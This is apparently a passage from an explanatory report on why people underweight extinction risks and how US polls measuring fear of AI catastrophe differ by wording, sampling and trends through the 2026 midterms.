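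Critics replied that the survey had also described these numbers as shares of the bird population, from much less than 1% to about 2%. Respondents who cared about the survival of the species could reasonably have seen little difference between them. The economist Richard Carson later reviewed many such surveys and reported that in most of them people offered more money when there was more to protect. But the offers often rise far less than the number of victims, and how much they should rise is still disputed.

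Paul Slovic, whose work on dread the previous section described, found something similar with human lives. He and his colleagues asked people to judge a programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued it more when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. Slovic argues that people respond strongly to the first few deaths and less and less to each further one, which he calls psychic numbing. As a hypothetical example, if concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, eight billion deaths would cause only about 32 times as much concern as eight million.

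Coleman and colleagues tried to make people more sensitive to the number of victims. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone on Earth would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a city of one million people. Answering about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so people did respond to the number of victims once they had a smaller number to compare it with.

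But their priorities did not change. When the researchers asked how to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five other needs, such as healthcare and education, both groups gave similar answers. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value also did not change priorities, although people who took it gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction, with a median of 5% compared with 12% for those without it.

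Average answers leaned slightly towards extinction in the first experiment and slightly towards the other needs in the second, two months later, so people's priorities may be less fixed than the researchers suggest. They may depend on something other than the number of victims or the distance in time. If so, telling people how many would die will do little to make extinction a higher priority for them.

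### How bad would extinction be?

Parfit also devised a test of whether people care about the loss of humanity's future, apart from the deaths. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was bigger than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only the second would prevent all future generations from existing.

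In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked a version of this question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations. The lesser disaster killed 80% of people, which made recovery more plausible. Respondents who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

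Most people did not find it so. The researchers also tried other versions of the question, and these are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad in each:

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People die, no prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | |
| Prompt to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | |
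| Survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

More people cared about the survival of the species when the question was about zebras. Schubert and colleagues think this is because respondents felt less for individual zebras and so paid more attention to the species as a whole. The sterility version, in which nobody dies early, was similarly meant to shift attention from individuals to the species. It doubled the share of people in Britain who cared about the species' survival, but the rise in the United States was small enough to be chance.

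In the long-term prompt, the researchers asked people to remember that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a terrible catastrophe, and would have none if it went extinct. Many people apparently hadn't thought of this, though some may have taken the prompt as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Half of the British respondents still saw the first difference as greater. In the utopia version, the researchers also told people that the future would be free of war, crime and depression. Respondents in another of the surveys expected the future to be about as good as the present, so the utopia results are weak evidence of how people value the future they expect.

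People who work on the problem are more likely than the public to find extinction uniquely bad. In a small group who named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of the 28 who gave the usual ranking held this view without any prompt.

The public's view is not obviously mistaken. Parfit's conclusion depends partly on whether adding more happy people makes the world better. The researchers asked 183 Americans about this, and the average answer was close to neutral. Someone can consistently believe that killing people is terrible and that failing to create them harms nobody. But people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that some others would change their minds if they thought about it longer.

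Schubert and colleagues suggest that these attitudes may partly explain why the world spends so little on existential risk. The attitudes may well explain why arguments about trillions of future lives have little effect on most people. But people don't need to care about the distant future to want to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 80% of humanity, which is more than six billion people.

### Does the danger feel far away?

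Psychological distance is how far off an event feels in time, place and likelihood, and how unlike one's own life it seems. According to construal level theory, people think of distant things more abstractly than close ones. *Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) explains how this tendency might weaken action on climate change if people see it as an abstract problem for somebody else.

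In 2012 Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested part of this idea with a representative British survey. People who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious effects in poor countries, which would fall on distant strangers, were also more willing to act. The survey could not show what caused what. Feeling close to climate change may cause worry, but people who already worry about it may also be quicker to see it in the weather.

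*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, a research review by Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), argued that distance does not explain inaction well. Opinion polls showed that most people already thought climate change was happening now and nearby. People who saw it as more distant did not always do less about it, and attempts to make it feel closer did not reliably lead to more action. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a paper on hikers affected by wildfires, also reports little evidence that such attempts work on their own.

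The British survey and the later review are compatible. People who feel far from climate change may worry less, but if they are a minority, their distance cannot explain why the majority does so little. The review also shows that people can feel a danger is close and still not act, so AI risk may not attract money even once it stops seeming like science fiction.

AI may seem close on some of the four kinds of distance and far on others. It is already part of many people's daily lives, but a catastrophe caused by it may still feel unlikely to them, regardless of when they think it would happen.

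### If the danger is only years away

Some people expect dangerous AI within a few years, and discounting reduces the weight of a near risk much less than that of a remote one. Economists have used the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs to estimate how they discount future years of their own lives. Estimates from one data set ranged from 1% to 14% a year. At those rates, a harm five years away counts for 52% to 95% as much as the same harm today. Under the hyperbolic formula with k at 0.25, it counts for 44% as much. Someone who discounts like this might pay half as much for prevention as someone who doesn't discount at all, but would have no reason to ignore the danger.

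Many of the researchers Field surveyed did not expect the danger so soon, and the public may not either. Schubert and colleagues cite two older studies in which most of the people who expected humanity to die out thought this was at least 500 years away. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe in 500 years disagrees with the worried researchers about timing, and new evidence could settle that without changing how much either cares about the future. Pollsters could distinguish later forecasts from less concern for the future by asking people when they expect a catastrophe, as well as how likely they think it is.

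People may still put off prevention when a danger is close, because the costs, such as lost sales, come first. But with k at 0.25 and a delay of five years, a hyperbolic discounter will still pay for a precaution if the expected loss it prevents is more than 2.25 times its cost. Discounting can therefore tip a close decision against prevention, but people who believe AI safety work is worth many times its cost need another explanation for why so few pay for it.

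## How do polls measure fear of AI, and why do their answers differ?

Low spending on prevention might reflect disbelief in the risk, but polls differ widely on how many Americans fear that AI could end humanity, with published figures from 4% to more than 60%. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 4% of adults would pick AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. That same month, YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. In May, Reuters published *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, about a poll it conducted with Ipsos. Public opinion is very unlikely to have swung from 4% to 61% in a few weeks, so differences in the questions must explain most of the gap.

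Later polls fall in between. When YouGov asked about concern again in June 2025, 43% said they were concerned. That October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults, and 53% thought it likely that AI would someday destroy humanity, according to Android Central. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

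| Poll | Question | Sample | Answers included | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list | 2,444 adults, opt-in | AI | 4% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned do you feel about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race"? | 1,000 adult citizens, opt-in | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
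| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Do you agree that AI could threaten humanity's future? | American adults | Agree | 61% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | How concerned are you about AI causing the end of the human race? | 1,112 adult citizens, opt-in | Very or somewhat concerned | 43% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity"? | 1,770 adults, online | Likely | 53% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 2,545 adults, random | High risk | 33% |

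### Rating a danger or ranking it

A ranking question records only the danger each person thinks is most likely. Someone who gives nuclear war a 40% chance of ending humanity and AI a 30% chance will pick nuclear war. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI, which came last of the five specific dangers listed. When YouGov had people rate nine possible causes one at a time, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The same public could easily give both answers. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes from a list of eleven, 16% included AI.

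Rating questions have the opposite fault, because people can say they are worried about one more thing without giving up another. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 25% of people were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. When people could choose only three causes in 2025, 2% chose an alien invasion. The 46% figure for AI is therefore weaker evidence of fear than it looks.

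The answers to a ranking question also depend on what else is on the list. In the 2025 YouGov poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats included AI, but 56% of Democrats included climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for AI. In the ABC poll, which covered extinction from AI on its own, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. Some of the reversal between the two polls may be a real change of mind, since President Trump had called the warnings a hoax by the time of the ABC poll.

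Being concerned about something is also different from thinking it likely. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a person who is "concerned" about extinction might mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. YouGov's respondents distinguished concern from likelihood to some extent, since 62% thought an act of God was a likely cause of humanity's end but only 42% were concerned about it. To measure anxiety alone, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives, and an estimated 72% worried a little or not at all. It had no comparable figure for other issues, so it could not say whether this level of worry was unusually low.

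General concern about AI is even more common. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, but this presumably includes worries about jobs, privacy and much else, so it is a poor measure of fear of extinction.

### Naming the danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asks an open question about the causes of extinction. Respondents answer in their own words, which shows whether they think of AI without being prompted. All six polls in the table used closed questions, which list the possible answers, so every respondent had just read or heard that AI might be a danger.

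Naming a danger can increase concern about it. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race when no cause was mentioned. That share rose to 66% when the poll then named nuclear weapons as the cause, and to 46% when it named AI. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons is concerned about extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

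### "Could", "will" and "by when"

Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI *could* threaten humanity's future. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can honestly say yes. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, only 10% thought AI could not end the human race, so up to 90% might have agreed that it could. A "threat to civilisation" also covers disasters that many people would survive. Another YouGov poll, from August 2023, shows the effect of asking what AI "could" do. In it, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the human race's existence, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023).

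Rethink Priorities instead asked about extinction by a deadline, and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. The deadline may explain much of the gap between these figures and YouGov's 44%, since YouGov's respondents could have been thinking of any time in the future.

People do not always change their answers when a poll changes the deadline. GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford, asked 2,000 Americans whether automation and AI would create or destroy more jobs. It gave different groups a deadline of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none, and found no clear difference between their answers. A longer deadline can only increase the chance of extinction, but it doesn't have to change the balance of jobs. Rethink Priorities also appears to have put both of its deadlines to the same people, who could see that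 the second answer ought to be higher. Similarly, people in the insurance experiments who saw only one probability barely reacted to its size. A pollster who wants to know whether people take time into account should give each group a single deadline.

### Which answers count as fear

Pollsters usually add several answers together to get a headline figure. In September 2026 Public First, polling for Politico, asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gives the total, 63%. Without the moderate answers, the total is 37%, close to the 33% who saw a high risk in the ABC poll a month later.

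The answer options also affect how many people count as concerned. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, from the summer of 2025, reported that 69% of people were concerned. The options were extremely, very, somewhat and not at all concerned, so anyone who felt even slightly uneasy had to choose one of the concerned answers. YouGov's scale includes "not very concerned". When YouGov asked in 2026 about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, 26% chose that answer and 41% were concerned.

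A middle option can also attract a large share of respondents. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked whether AI would do more harm or good, and 46% said about equal amounts of each. When Rethink Priorities asked in April, it let people lean slightly one way or the other, and only an estimated 19% were neutral. The share expecting more good than harm was 48%, compared with 9% in Monmouth's poll. Wording may also explain some of the difference, because Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which probably made it sound more alarming.

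Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Reuters/Ipsos pollsters asked people whether they agreed that AI was a threat, which left the poll open to this bias. The Hill reports that 22% disagreed and 17% were not sure. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll on the likelihood of various outcomes, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass humans, 63% that it would get beyond human control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 14% expected AI to destroy humanity without ever surpassing it. This is possible, since a fairly unintelligent machine could do great damage with the right weapons, but it seems odd that so many people would believe it.

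In a poll with The Economist, YouGov (2026) likewise found that majorities agreed with most statements about AI, both favourable and critical. People may just have mixed feelings. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and also whether they supported it. It found that 59% agreed and 58% supported it, so the word "agree" seems to have made no difference. But both questions still encouraged people to say yes, so a better test would ask half the sample about the opposite statement.

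### How firm are the answers?

YouGov tried to find out whether its earlier questions had influenced the 46% who said they were concerned. Its original poll of 20,810 adults first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether people supported a pause in AI development, and then asked about concern. The pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics complained that this could frighten people into saying they were concerned.

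When YouGov repeated the poll, it moved the question about a pause to the end and dropped the one about intelligence. The new poll first asked about the chance of human extinction from any cause, added eight other dangers, and skipped the question about concern for people who had already called extinction by AI impossible. The results hardly changed, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned in the first poll, and 18% and 28% in the second.

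This is good evidence that the original order alone did not produce the 46%, but weaker evidence that order never matters, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the frightening preamble should have lowered concern, while making people think about nine ways humanity could die out might have raised it. YouGov also kept the word "concerned" and counted the same two answers in its total, and the other polls suggest that these choices matter more.

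In the repeat, YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three wordings of the question about a pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with only the case for a pause and 60% with both sides. Each group had only about 330 people, so YouGov could easily have missed a real difference of five points. The original poll, which gave only the case for a pause in the same words, had found 69% support, perhaps because it came soon after the open letter calling for a pause, or because of the questions asked beforehand.

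Many people may also form their opinion on the spot. In an American experiment from around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Human extinction from AI is a real topic, but 40% of YouGov's respondents in August 2025 said they understood the issues surrounding AI not very much or not at all. If everyone improvises from the same cues, the total can stay at 46% even though many individuals would answer differently next week. Pollsters would have to ask the same people twice to detect this.

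People might also hide what they think, for fear of looking unhinged or naive. Rethink Priorities tested for this by asking respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. So people may have slightly understated their own fears, or just overestimated everyone else's.

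### Asking for a number

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people, so in June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero.

Rethink Priorities reports that in April, 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely". That poll asked about shorter deadlines, but the contrast with 13% suggests that many people who call an event "not at all likely" would still give it some chance. On these figures, few Americans completely rule out the danger, which matters because even a 1% chance of extinction means a large expected loss.

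The exact numbers are not very reliable. Rethink Priorities warned that people may not understand what different probabilities imply, and that the wording and the options could easily change their answers. Estimates also vary widely between surveys. Coleman and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% among Americans for extinction from *any* cause, a third of what Rethink Priorities found for AI alone. The samples and years differ, but the public is unlikely to have become so much less worried about extinction between 2023 and 2026.

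### Who takes part

An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys. Pollsters weight their answers to match the population on traits such as age, education and past votes, but people who enjoy answering surveys may differ from other people in ways that weighting can't fix. The ABC poll used a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people can still decline to join.

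*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes the Rethink Priorities poll of April 2023. Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and earned about 93 cents each. They saw only that the survey concerned "current attitudes", so an interest in AI should not have drawn them in. The sample missed people who are never online, roughly 7% of adults. Where infrequent internet users differed from the rest, they tended to be more concerned about AI, so if anything the poll may have slightly understated concern.

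Sampling cannot explain much of the range from 4% to 61%. In the summer of 2025, YouGov drew two samples of about 1,100 people from the same panel, seven weeks apart. In one, 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race, and in the other, 16% put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. Changing the question made a difference of 27 points, while the margins of error were about four points.

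### Separating likelihood from impact

To learn how large an expected loss people have in mind, pollsters need to ask about likelihood and harm separately. GovAI did this in the survey it published in 2019, years before ChatGPT. Its respondents each rated some of 15 global risks for how likely they were and how much impact they would have. These are the average ratings for seven of them:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact score |
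| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied for the lowest average likelihood of the 15 risks and had the second-lowest average impact. Multiplying the two averages puts it last, just below synthetic biology. The product is only a rough measure of expected loss, and "harmful consequences of AI" could mean anything from a biased hiring program to extinction. Naming specific harms again seems to have raised the estimates. When GovAI asked about 13 particular problems with AI, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, respondents' average estimate of the chance that each would affect large numbers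 of people around the world ranged from 58% to 71%. The average for harmful consequences of AI in general was 45%, even though that category includes all 13 problems.

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked experts and the public the same questions in October 2023. They described 18 ways AI might harm society, from monopolies and loss of privacy to terrorist attacks and the collapse of civilisation. For extinction, they asked how likely it was that "in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction". People answered on a slider from 0% to 100%, then rated the impact on a second slider from negligible to catastrophic.

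Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap was larger for damage. The researchers report these differences as model coefficients. If the coefficients are in log-odds, as is usual for this type of model, voters would give about 58% to a risk that experts rated 50% likely, and about 66 out of 100 for damage where experts gave 50. Both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. Compared with experts, voters gave especially high ratings to the likelihood of existential risks, and to both the likelihood and the damage of misuse, such as terrorism.

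So ordinary people can distinguish an unlikely disaster from a mild one, but they can't show this when a poll asks how "concerned" they are. The size of the gap between experts and voters is less certain. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had written machine-learning papers and 118 completed the survey, so unusually worried or unusually dismissive experts may have been more willing to reply. The sample of 396 voters was weighted so heavily that its results are about as precise as those from a random sample of 140. Voters may also push sliders further than experts do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist.

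### What would people pay for?

Questions about concern are good for tracking opinion over time if the pollster keeps the wording the same, because their biases should then stay roughly constant. Open questions show what people think of unprompted. The best way to find out whether people disbelieve in the risk is to ask for the probability of a catastrophe by a given date and publish the full range of answers, including the zeros.

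These questions are poor guides to support for spending because none asks people to give anything up. Asking people to rank political issues is a better guide, because AI safety has to compete with hospitals and schools for public money. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a June 2026 poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

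Questions about trade-offs are also useful. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, 73% thought it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the reverse. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, 55% called slowing down AI development a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Slowing down would cost money, so this answer is a closer measure of support for prevention than any of the six figures in the table of polls. But the question did not mention the cost, which made it easier to favour safety.

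The best guide to what people would pay would be a question that names a sum. A pollster could describe a programme to reduce the risk, tell one group that it would add $20 a year to their taxes, another $100 and another $500, and see how quickly support falls as the sum rises. The answers would still be hypothetical, and people may promise more than they would pay, but the poll would at least show whether the 33% who see a high risk of extinction would offer more to prevent it than the 67% who don't.

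## How worried are people now, and how high does AI rank among their priorities?

At least four organisations have tracked trends in Americans' views of AI by repeating the same question. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, repeating a question from a year earlier. Reuters and Ipsos ask about AI's effect on society, most recently in the September poll covered by The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts those who name AI.

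| Pollster | Answer counted | Share giving it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |
| Existential Risk Observatory | AI named as a possible cause of extinction | 7% (December 2022), 12% (April 2023), 15% (April 2024), 24% (December 2025), 34% (August 2026) |

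GovAI's survey, published in 2019, is older than any of these, but its questions were different, so it can't extend the series backwards.

Nearly all of the rise in Pew's series came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. The share of Americans who are mainly concerned about AI has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and the latest poll has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The share who are mainly excited halved over the five years, from 18% to 9%.

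Quinnipiac's series rose later, with the share expecting AI to do more harm than good growing by 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so many of the new pessimists may previously have had no view. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports 53% in September, which is too close to March's figure to count as a fall. Pew probably missed this rise because it offers the answer "equally concerned and excited", which more than a third of people choose. Someone with mixed feelings could become slightly more negative and still give that answer.

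The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll may be due to chance, since it is no larger than the margin of error. Only 11% thought AI was having a positive effect, and half the sample chose neither answer.

### Thinking of AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory's share has grown almost fivefold, and the growth has sped up. It took 32 months to double from 12% to 24%, then rose another ten points in eight months. But each survey had only about 300 respondents, all from Prolific, the opt-in panel that Rethink Priorities also used. A ten-point change would be unlikely to arise by chance in random samples of this size, but people who answer surveys for money may hear more about AI than other people do. The Observatory also warns that some respondents didn't take the questions seriously and that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself, so the upward trend is more trustworthy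 than the exact percentage.

YouGov found no such growth when it named the danger, with 46% concerned in April 2023 and 43% in June 2025. Both results could be right if more people now think of AI when someone mentions extinction, but the share who say they are worried when a pollster brings up AI hasn't grown. YouGov's second poll came before the security incidents of summer 2026, though, so worry may have grown since.

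Much of the general concern about AI is about jobs. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers who feared for their own job rose from 21% to 30%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share expecting fewer jobs over the next two decades rose less, from 64% to 71% over two years. The Pew and Quinnipiac series in the table could therefore rise or fall considerably even if people's views on the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

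### Slower, but faster than China

Several pollsters asked about the speed of AI development in September 2026, shortly after Amodei's essay. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Boston 25 News. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. About as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half wanted it to prioritize competing with China. People rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

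In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI systems to assess their safety. Another 47% wanted to slow development for the same purpose, 14% wanted it to continue at the same speed and 5% wanted it to go faster. In total, 77% favored slowing or pausing, compared with the 55% who told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be a good thing. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down, which may explain part of the gap. Far more people also gave no view in the Reuters/Ipsos poll (32%) than in Quinnipiac's (4%).

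CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll from the same month in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. The September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same order, and 73% of its respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Most CBS respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, yet they also wanted development to slow down, and very few wanted to stop it.

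These wishes conflict unless China slows down too, or unless people think their country can safely give up some of its lead. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 81% said safety should come before staying ahead in innovation, though 69% of the same sample called it important to keep competing with China. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll also chose safety.

### Age, party and country

Age seems to make little difference to overall worry. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that in Pew's June 2026 poll, 59% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 55% of those under 30 and 47% of those aged 50 to 64. AP-NORC instead found under-30s more worried than people over 60. In Quinnipiac's March poll, between 35% and 39% of every generation born after 1945 were very concerned. Young people's views have changed the most, with the share of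 under-30s who are mainly concerned rising from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. The youngest generation is also the most pessimistic about work, with 81% expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 57% of the oldest.

Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The Pew analysis *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) found that Republicans were more concerned from 2021, but that the parties were level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%. In March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. In September, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. CBS found that views did not closely follow party, so the size of the gap depends on the question. The parties differ mostly in how concerned they are,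 since 78% of Republicans in the March poll were at least somewhat concerned.

The March poll also found that Americans grew more pessimistic about AI as more of them used it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Using AI may still make some individuals less afraid of it. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The gap narrows to 79% versus 70% when people who were somewhat concerned are included. People rated their own knowledge, and only about 200 claimed to know a great deal.

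Americans may be unusually worried about AI. Concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). But in Coleman and colleagues' small online samples, the median Chinese estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was three times the American median. Neither comparison isolates extinction from AI, so the American trends are a poor guide to what people in other countries fear.

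### How voters rank AI

In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 voters for The Argument, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain found that 25% thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did rank AI there.

So roughly one in 14 of the voters who thought AI would probably end humanity put it among their top two issues, compared with about one in 18 of all other voters. The difference is small enough that rounding could account for it. Most voters who prioritized AI seem to have had reasons other than expecting extinction.

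This is good evidence that some people believe in the risk but rank it low. But the figures would look the same if many of the 27% had answered without much conviction, or if they accepted the danger in a poll and ignored it in their decisions. The other 73% did not call extinction likely, so disbelief could still explain why most voters do not demand prevention.

AI looks more important when voters can rate each issue separately. The AP-NORC and Gallup results below come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), and the Reuters/Ipsos results come from *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026).

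| Poll, autumn 2026 | Rating counted | AI or data centres | Another issue in the same poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC | Among the most important issues | AI, 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup | Extremely important | Building data centres, 30% | Iran, 47% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Very important or most important | Limiting data centres, 42% | Keeping transgender women and girls out of women's sports, 38% |

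People could name as many issues as they liked, so the 35% is less striking than it sounds. The percentages for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the war with Iran and AI add up to 337%, which means the average person named more than three of the five. AI was named least often of these.

At most a small share of voters chose AI when polls asked for their single top issue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves 13% for all other issues, including AI. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 28% chose threats to democracy, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% health care, which leaves 16% for everything else.

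Voters also had less settled views about AI than about older issues. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) asked registered voters which party would do a better job on seven issues. On AI, 42% chose the Democrats and 29% the Republicans, while 16% had no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the other six issues. In the same poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI, but they might still choose a candidate for other reasons.

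### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 after many of them campaigned against data centres. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. But the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the poll question as being about "AI and data centers" together.

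With either wording, the answers cannot show that fear of catastrophe moved votes, because a voter who expected AI to end humanity and one who expected a higher electricity bill could both have chosen "crucial". The 23% also does not show that AI has become more important to voters since June, when 6% put it in their top two. The exit poll let people call any number of things crucial, and it covered data centres, which The Argument's question did not mention.

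By one count, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Another tracker found that 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading late on election night, with about a dozen still to be counted. Some measures banned data centres or paused construction, while others only advised officials to act. Local campaigners presumably pushed for votes where they expected to win, so the industry's 40 losses in 41 votes overstate how one-sided national opinion is. But opposition is still broad, and 76% of voters in the NBC poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

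It is harder to say how much this helped the Democrats. An economist at the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump. CBS News (2026) interpreted its exit poll as showing a referendum on Trump, with the cost of living crucial for majorities of young voters, Latinos and women. A second CBS News report, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), called data centres a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial one.

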